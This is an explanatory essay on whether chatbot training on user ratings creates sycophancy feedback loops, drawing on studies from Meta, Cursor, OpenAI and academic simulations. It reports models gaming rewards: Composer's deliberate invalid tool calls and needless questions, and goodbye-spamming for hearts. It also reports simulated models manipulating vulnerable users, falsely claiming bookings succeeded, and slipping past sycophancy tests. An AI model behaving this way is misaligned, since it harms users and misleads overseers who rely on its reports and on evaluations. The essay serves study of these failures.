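Because hearts are rare, these gains amount to roughly 1,100 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 per cent. The interval is also calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

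The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts the most weight sometimes moved to end conversations by repeatedly saying goodbye. In one conversation, it did this in response to a user's repeated gibberish.

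This happened because people tend to leave a heart when they are signing off, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The end of a pleasant conversation led to both the goodbye and the heart, much as an interest in shopping led to clicks on both of Bing's advertisements. Saying goodbye sooner does not make a conversation more pleasant, but the reward model could not distinguish correlation from cause.

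Goodbyes account for little of the rise in hearts. The version with the highest weight said "bye" in about 2 per cent more of its answers. If each of those answers drew twice the usual number of hearts, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent, but the total rose by 28 per cent. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The team caught the goodbyes because they were odd and easy to count, but a general drift towards cheerfulness is harder to classify as a fault.

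Han and colleagues report only one round of this training. The hearts came from earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model stayed fixed while the new versions trained, and the team does not describe using hearts from the live test for further training. The flaw that favored "bye" was therefore in the reward from the start.

A second round of training would not necessarily have made the chatbot say "bye" even more often. The advertising algorithm in the 2016 paper counts clicks, so showing an advertisement more often raises its score. Meta's reward model estimates the chance that each message will get a heart, and saying "bye" more often does not by itself raise that chance. It might even lower it, since a goodbye in the middle of a conversation is probably less welcome than one at the end. The loop would amplify itself only if people became more likely to reward each goodbye as goodbyes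 became more common.

### Simulated users with fixed preferences

Simulating users lets researchers run many rounds of training cheaply and study harmful advice without giving it to real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Standard RLHF learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. KTO can use such ratings because it needs only separate examples of good and bad answers.

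In each round, the current model held a new batch of conversations with simulated users. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then made answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely. The next round used the updated model.

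The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | Behaviour the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encouraging the habit |
| Booking help | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claiming success, or talking the user out of booking |
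| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The original model, a small version of Llama 3 with safety training, rarely behaved harmfully outside the advice setting. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, the trained model praised a simulated pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The team found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

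Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in a real product.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction would presumably not rate it highly for encouraging the addiction. To make the therapy setting more realistic, Williams and colleagues divided its users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their habit, while the others preferred sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

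Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest average score, because encouraging everyone would lose points with 98 per cent of users and encouraging nobody would lose points with the other 2 per cent.

The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users whose profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, the profiles and opening messages did not distinguish the two groups, so the model had to rely on how users responded during the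 conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

Paid annotators offer fewer such opportunities, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, while a chatbot with a memory may have a lot of information about its user. If 2 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had been vulnerable in this way, that would have been 10 million people.

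The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although the model had not written out any reasoning during training. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but the result suggests that a developer could read a model's stated reasons and still miss the problem.

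### Why the sycophancy tests missed it

OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update. The simulated therapy chatbot shows that such a test may not be enough. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two published sycophancy tests. In the first, models answer quiz questions, some of which include a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and the test measures whether the hint changes their accuracy. In the second, models comment on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and the test measures whether their comments become more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

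Most of the trained models scored about the same as the original on the tests, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. The test questions contained nothing to suggest a vulnerable user, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour. Mixing standard safety data into the training made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without removing much of the harm.

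*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots, helps explain this by distinguishing benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed prompts, from real use, where the model and the user together determine the prompts. Even a test with realistic users could miss the problem if testers looked only at the average. If the model gave harmful answers to every gameable user and nobody else, the overall rate of harm would be 2 per cent.

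A language model acting as a judge identified most of the harmful therapy answers when it was given the conversations themselves, but it often missed subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings. Outside testers also would not normally have access to the training conversations.

The simulated raters followed the same instructions in every round, so a given answer to a given user would have earned about the same rating throughout. The steady growth in harm looks like a self-reinforcing loop, but it came from a model gradually learning to exploit a fixed, wrong reward. Repeated rounds still mattered, because each one started from a slightly more harmful model, which was more likely to produce the next, more extreme answer for the raters to reward. Real users might have become more dependent on the chatbot, or more suspicious of it, but the simulation could not represent such changes.

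### A new version every five hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor runs many rounds of training with real users. It first tried this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

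0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor could release a new version and collect data for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying the two shows that the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they did not want.

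In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated sessions that resemble real ones as closely as possible, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer is harder to simulate than a computer. They therefore added training on real users' reactions.

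Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it, and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day. In a live comparison, the new model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new model also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which may account for part of the improvement. At Chai, a one-second delay alone had shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

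The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses for actions such as opening a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so when Composer was likely to fail at a task, it could avoid a penalty by making an invalid call. Composer learned to do this, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

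The second evasion was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Tab's simplified reward gives a score of zero for doing nothing, which is useful because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. For an agent asked to do a job, the same score rewards avoiding the work. Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect on questions, cutting them in half. Programmers and people chatting with an assistant presumably both want some questions and not others, so the difference came from what each company happened to reward.

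### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's reaction and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real programmers have work to finish and will object if the model does not help, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

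The argument depends on a stated condition, that the reward "truly captures what users want". The reward did not meet that condition when Composer asked needless questions. Some users were probably annoyed, but their annoyance did not lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour. Cursor's staff found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

Meta's users did not expose the problem either. They left more hearts for the version that kept saying goodbye, so it scored best of the three on the measure Meta was training on. The evidence against it came from the helpfulness scores and from staff who read the answers.

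The simulated conversations suggest two more reasons why users may not object. In the therapy setting, the people most at risk liked the harmful answers. In the booking setting, users could not see that anything had gone wrong. A real traveller might not discover that there was no ticket until they reached the airport, long after rating the conversation.

Cursor's argument is therefore strongest when users can quickly see that an answer is bad and have a reason to care. Programming often meets these conditions, because broken code tends to fail when someone runs it, and Composer usually receives feedback within an hour. An edit also has to meet a higher standard to stay in the code than to be liked. But code with a hidden security flaw can remain in a project for years, and the model would still be rewarded for writing it.

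Programmers' reactions can also mislead in less dramatic ways. GitHub originally trained its Copilot assistant to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub, explains that the company later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Users exposed the problem by complaining that the measure did not reflect what they needed, which the acceptance rate had not shown. In response, GitHub began to count how much of the suggested code they kept.

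Feedback may also become less precise as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But small faults can be hard to see in a finished result. Cursor notes in its account of training a later model, Composer 2.5, that one failed tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the fall in editing to a quirk in Cursor's reward formula, which never made asking a question less attractive than editing, however rarely the model edited. They write that the fall would have been steep if they had not intervened. Cursor's training does feed back on itself, since each version produces the conversations that train the next, but a runaway loop isn't needed to explain the fall. The formula would have pushed the model in the same direction even if users had reacted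 the same way every time.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta later published a longer record of repeated training with live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The explicit goal was to increase engagement. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

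After each release, Meta selected conversations from the app and had paid annotators compare possible answers. It used their choices to update the reward model, trained the next version, and tested it on some of the app's users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both the number of people who used the characters and how much they used them.

Nie and colleagues gave users' reactions a smaller part in the reward than the study of hearts did. They built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up, but decided these were too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The team compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, even when the questions led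 to a better answer later. Meta used the predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

Unlike in the simulations, the signal changed between rounds. The reward model from September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5 per cent of comparisons from its own period, but in only 57.2 per cent of those from October. When annotators chatted with the chatbot themselves, agreement fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, no better than chance. The annotators' instructions had stayed almost the same, so the conversations or the answers had probably changed. The new versions of the chatbot may have been partly responsible, but users, characters and features were changing too.

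The twelfth version shows how such training can fail. The reward model trained on conversations from the app scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. A second reward model, trained on Meta's internal conversations, did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, but they used them 2.9 per cent less.

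This result gives Cursor's argument some support, because real users revealed a fault that the main reward model had missed. This was possible because Meta measured users' behaviour separately from the score it had trained the model to raise. But the test would not have revealed a fault that made people use the app more.

The twelfth version also used far more emojis than most earlier ones. Meta changed its instructions to annotators and its training data, and the next three versions used fewer. Nie and colleagues describe the process as "self-correcting", but staff noticed the problem and corrected it. This episode shows that a closely supervised loop can recover from a bad round, but not what would have happened without the staff.

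*SAGE* (2026) describes a much faster loop, in which developers revise a live chatbot's instructions about every 48 hours. An automated system looks for failures in recent conversations and proposes new instructions. Up to three versions that pass a clinical review then compete with the current one, and the developers keep whichever brings the most users back the next day. The review is a useful check because selecting for return visits can also favour flattery, as it did when OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o.

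One of Meta's smaller experiments comes closest to showing how a chatbot could amplify its own habits. Nie and colleagues suspected that the model was copying emojis from earlier messages in a conversation, so they removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, which meant the reward could no longer favour them directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model had picked up the habit from the conversation history and exaggerated it.

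That experiment used a fixed set of conversations, so the additional emojis did not affect later prompts. In the full process, however, Meta takes new prompts from conversations with its latest model. If that model uses more emojis, the next version will be trained on more of them and may use even more. Nie and colleagues did not measure this second round, and Meta now cleans up the prompts before using them.

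## Do users change in ways that feed the loop?

Meta's emoji experiment suggests that a chatbot could amplify a habit by learning from its own earlier conversations, even if its users never changed. For a loop to run through the users, the chatbot's behaviour also has to change who gives ratings, how they rate, or what they believe. If the same people keep rating the chatbot and their tastes stay the same, their ratings amount to a fixed reward, as the simulated users' ratings did, and don't push harder in each round.

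### Who stays to rate

Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and half dislike it. The first group gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time and the second group 40 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. If 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second leave each month, the first group makes up about two thirds of the users after six months. The same answer now gets a thumbs-up 66 per cent of the time, although nobody has changed their mind. If the developer trains on these ratings and the chatbot flatters more, people who dislike flattery may leave faster.

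Users' tastes seem to vary enough for this to happen. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one and the rest preferred a different style. Those who chose the agreeable one tended to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful.

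There is less evidence that people who dislike flattery leave. In a three-week study by the same team, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these chatbots or used none. About 16 per cent of those with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not detectably differ between the three styles. But the team paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, while ordinary users who dislike flattery can switch to a competitor without losing money.

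OpenAI has not published which users returned more often to the flattering version in its April 2025 test. Heavy users may matter most, since they have more opportunities to rate. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may have been a cause or a symptom of these outcomes. In either case, a company that counts every rating equally could give these users disproportionate influence.

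### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon let paying users return to GPT-4o, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests are good evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, but weak evidence that it had changed anyone's taste, because a person who had enjoyed its warmth from the first day would have missed it just as much. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that users had objected to too much affirmation and then objected again when the assistant became cold, but these may have been different people.

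The episode shows that users' reactions, such as attachment to a chatbot, can also shape it through managers' decisions, even if no thumbs-up ratings are used in training. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality.

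### How people rate agreement

The most detailed experiments on how people judge a flattering chatbot are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the journal version added a third, bringing the total to 2,405.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a chatbot's verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares the ratings of people whose chatbot took their side with those of people whose chatbot did not.

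| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the third experiment, some participants were told that the verdict came from a person. They rated it more highly than others rated the same text when it was attributed to an AI, but flattery influenced both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally.

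These experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral condition, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot and participants still found the agreeable one more helpful and felt better after talking to it.

A similar pattern appears in politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable, so a developer might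 be able to keep much of the warmth that users reward without the slant that changes their opinions.

These results all show that people like agreement, which is enough to make their ratings a poor reward. A self-reinforcing loop would require people to reward agreement more after they have had more of it. Cheng and colleagues name a feedback loop as a risk but did not test for one. After a single session, they measured people's trust and their wish to return.

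The three-week study comes closer to testing this, because each participant kept the same chatbot throughout. Participants came to feel slightly more understood by their chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one, although neither remembered earlier conversations. Other reactions, such as mood after a session, stayed flat or declined a little. People with the agreeable chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, but this shift appeared early and then persisted. In most of the results, people's liking for agreement seems stable rather than growing.

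People who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. This suggests how an appetite for a chatbot's approval might grow, since that approval may become more valuable if conversations with friends become less satisfying. But the participants spent no less time with other people, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference would widen.

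Over a longer period, what people say they want from AI has changed little. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years later, the share who used such systems daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, but 92 per cent agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. People may still reward things they would not put in such a description.

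The team had also trained models on the 2023 ratings, and participants rated them 4 to 6 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale in blind comparisons. The trained models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Each point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.25 points higher, so the added sycophancy would account for roughly one point of the improvement. Old ratings could thus still produce a model that people liked, partly for its sycophancy, as one would expect if tastes had changed little. The team trained only one round of models, so it could not test whether using them would change the next ratings.

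People's preferences can also drift for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) studied people who answered similar questions over several sessions. For some participants, models trained on one session's answers tended to become less accurate over time. Such drift makes old feedback less useful, but it amplifies a chatbot's habits only if people drift towards those habits.

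### From a slight bias to a larger one

Users' beliefs can change even if their taste for flattery does not. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

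A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were balanced at the start, but by the last block of trials, 61 per cent were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias from earlier trials. When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

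The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces don't predict which answer a person will give, a network makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". It then classified every set as "more sad". When they instead trained it on correct labels, with just enough changed to create the same 3-point lean, its answers also leaned by 3 points.

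This difference could determine whether the loop amplifies. In the main experiment, the lean went from 3 points in the first group to 15 in the network and 11 in the last group. Retraining the network on the last group's answers would have started the next round with a lean almost four times as large. With the cleaner labels, the network's lean would have been only 3 points. If people had picked up three quarters of it, as they did with the 15-point lean, it would have shrunk to just over 2.

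The researchers call the result a feedback loop, but they did not run that second round. Different people took part at each stage, and the network never learned from anyone it had influenced. The researchers also don't know how long the bias lasts. In another task, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, so the same kind of influence can also spread corrections. Users' ratings of chatbots are noisy too, so the first step is plausible for those ratings, but nobody in these experiments rated answers by how much they liked them.

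### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the exchange of beliefs between language models and their users could leave a whole population confident in something false. In the paper's mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. A language model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to each person. People treat the report as independent evidence, but it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The language model then learns from these overconfident beliefs and repeats them.

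With N − 1 people, the outcome depends on the quantity

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the language model gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the language model's. This is the loop gain for confidence. If it is at most one, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above one, the early measurements, with their errors, are repeated so often that later evidence can't catch up, and the group settles on a false value. For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a source that speaks for a larger group, so a large population does not automatically exceed the threshold. Fact-checking and other outside evidence would also work against lock-in.

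They looked for signs of the process in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with GPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, especially on morality, politics and religion, and found that the trend turned downward when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. The long-run trend was less clear, because diversity on those subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

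Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users across the updates. Diversity fell on all six of their measures, but only two declines were statistically significant. This evidence is unusual and valuable because the same people were tracked as the model changed. But people may have used each new version for different tasks, and a narrower range of topics does not mean anyone's beliefs changed. Qiu and colleagues also do not know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations like these.

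### Delusional spirals

In the most alarming reports, a chatbot encourages a user's false belief until the belief dominates the person's life. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would take down the internet. Anderson and colleagues summarise accounts in which the chatbot still affirmed the story after users voiced doubts or asked for a sanity check. Families describe users who, over weeks, relied more on the chatbot, lost sleep and withdrew from other people, and who sometimes ended up in hospital.

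Case reports like these show what can happen, but not how often. The New York Times found its nearly 50 cases by looking for them, so they are neither a complete count nor a random sample. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. It is also weak evidence about GPT-4o, which the more cautious GPT-5 had replaced. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

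A user's beliefs can reinforce themselves even when the chatbot is not retrained. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become deluded. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. This process is distinct from the drift of a model within one conversation.

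Spirals would feed a training loop only if the people caught in them also rewarded the answers that encouraged them, and the developer trained on those rewards. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, 2 per cent of users were enough to teach a model to treat them differently from everyone else, so people in spirals could influence a model even though they might be too few to affect the average. There is no public evidence on how people in real spirals rated their conversations.

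### The missing experiment

A full demonstration would follow the same users across several models, each retrained on those users' reactions to the previous one. No such study seems to have been published, and the closest studies each leave out part of the loop.

| Study | Were the same people followed? | Was the model retrained on their reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, for three weeks | No |
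| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, two years apart | Once |
| Glickman and Sharot | Only within a session | No, the network learned from other people |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Yes, for the most active users | Unknown |

Meta's published account of the 15 versions of its social chatbot comes closer to showing the loop because it compares versions of the model, but it does not trace how individual users' tastes changed. Standard tests of sycophancy would not show those changes either. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that none of the measures they reviewed assessed how people perceive the behaviour.

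A chatbot company could adapt the experiment proposed for recommenders by randomly splitting new users into two groups. It would retrain the first group's chatbot every month on that group's ratings and leave the second group's chatbot unchanged. Each month, both groups would also rate the same fixed set of answers, some candid and some flattering. If the first group's chatbot became more flattering but the group's ratings of the fixed answers stayed level with the second group's, the model would be learning a taste users already had. If the first group also came to prefer the flattering answers more each month, the users would be changing too. The company would also have to keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot.

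## Was the GPT-4o failure a loop or a wrong reward?

The public facts about GPT-4o fit three explanations. Its sycophancy may have reinforced itself, as ratings of an agreeable model were used to train a more agreeable one. Users may simply like flattery, so that optimizing strongly for their ratings once was enough to cause the problem. Or the model may have picked up most of its sycophancy before it was trained on anyone's preferences.

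More than one of these explanations can be true, but each needs a different fix. A developer can weaken a loop or replace a wrong reward, but if the model was already sycophantic, they have to change the earlier training data.

### The case for a loop

GPT-4o seems to have become flattering over more than one update, since Altman's complaint also covered the March version that OpenAI later restored. By then, OpenAI had been training on users' reactions for months. If that training had already made ChatGPT more agreeable, users were rating agreeable answers, and their ratings helped train the next version.

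That feeds the model's behavior back into its training. For the loop to reinforce itself, the reward advantage of flattery must also grow with each round. Collecting ratings on a more agreeable model does not by itself make that advantage grow, because a reward model that predicts thumbs-up, like Meta's model that predicts hearts, does not score an answer higher merely because such answers have become more common.

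Something else would have to raise flattery's advantage. Users who dislike flattery might leave, or those who stay might come to like it more. The company's decisions could also be part of the loop. If managers respond to good ratings for one update, such as GPT-4o's early success on LM Arena, by giving ratings more weight in the next, flattery's advantage grows without any change in users.

The possible feedback route through OpenAI has the most evidence, since the company added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April. But outsiders do not know how heavily OpenAI weighted that signal, so they cannot tell whether users' reactions counted for more with each update. OpenAI also said it had neglected how users' interactions "evolve over time", but this could mean that users change or only that they tire of flattery.

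### How a fixed reward produces growth

A reward that never changes can also make a model steadily more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this happens. They assume ideal training, which finds the best possible balance between a high reward and the KL penalty. The trained model then gives answer y to prompt x with probability

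π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger β. Training reweights the answers the starting model would already have given, by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward.

The change in how often a behaviour occurs therefore equals the covariance between the behaviour and exp(βr) under the starting model, divided by Z. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(βr). "Amplifies" in the paper's title means only that training makes sycophancy more common. The reward stays fixed throughout training, so the model's behaviour does not feed back into it.

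In the simplest case, a model either agrees with a user's false belief or answers candidly. Suppose it agrees 20 per cent of the time, so the odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the scaled reward, βr, is 0.5 higher for every agreeable answer than for every candid one, training multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The new odds are 0.41, so the model now agrees 29 per cent of the time.

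What happens next depends on where the developer starts the following round. The table compares three possibilities.

| Round | Same reward, original model each time | Same reward, latest model each time | Latest model, advantage grows by half each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 29% | 40% | 47% |
| 3 | 29% | 53% | 73% |
| 4 | 29% | 65% | 94% |
| 5 | 29% | 75% | 99% |

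Only the last column contains a self-reinforcing loop. When each round starts from the latest model but keeps the same reward, agreement still rises to 75 per cent. Each round adds exactly 0.5 to the log-odds of agreement, so two runs that begin slightly apart stay the same distance apart on that scale, and the loop gain is one. The percentages alone could easily suggest a loop, because their rise speeds up at first, from 9 points in the first round to 12 in the third. Growth over several updates therefore doesn't prove that a system is reinforcing itself unless the advantage of the agreeable answers also grows.

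OpenAI wrote that each update involves new post-training, and that post-training begins with a pre-trained base model. If every GPT-4o update had restarted from the same base with the same reward, sycophancy should have stayed level, as in the first column, so a rise from one update to the next would require a change in the reward or in the earlier stages. One possible change is in the example answers that the base model learns to imitate. Existing models write some of these answers, so an agreeable habit could pass from one version to the next without any user ratings.

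A fixed reward can also seem harmless in one update and do a good deal of damage in the next if the developer trains harder on it, because exponential weights give great influence to a few highly rated answers. Suppose candid answers all score 0, while nine in ten agreeable answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 3. The agreeable answers score lower on average. With gentle training, at β = 0.1, their share of all answers falls very slightly from 20 per cent. At β = 1, it rises to 39 per cent.

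### Does the reward favour agreement?

The formula explains what training does with a reward, but the reward must already favour agreement. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and Shapira and colleagues show that whether it favours agreement depends on the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the model can reproduce people's choices exactly, the agreeing answer's average reward advantage in these pairs equals the average log-odds that people prefer it.

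Because the average is in log-odds, a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. If people choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Correction then gets a higher reward than agreement, even though most people prefer the agreeable answer in nine of the ten pairs.

To test which answers real reward models score higher, the team took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the rest.

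The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the theory, but it also shows that a typical reward model does not favour flattery on every prompt. These questions had correct answers, though, and a reward model has less basis for scoring replies when someone asks whether a cereal cafe is a good idea.

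ChatGPT's thumbs ratings may favour agreement more than ordinary preference data does, because the person who rates an answer also wrote the question. A user who believes something false may reward an answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may know it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the prompt's author therefore produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

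### Sycophancy before preference training

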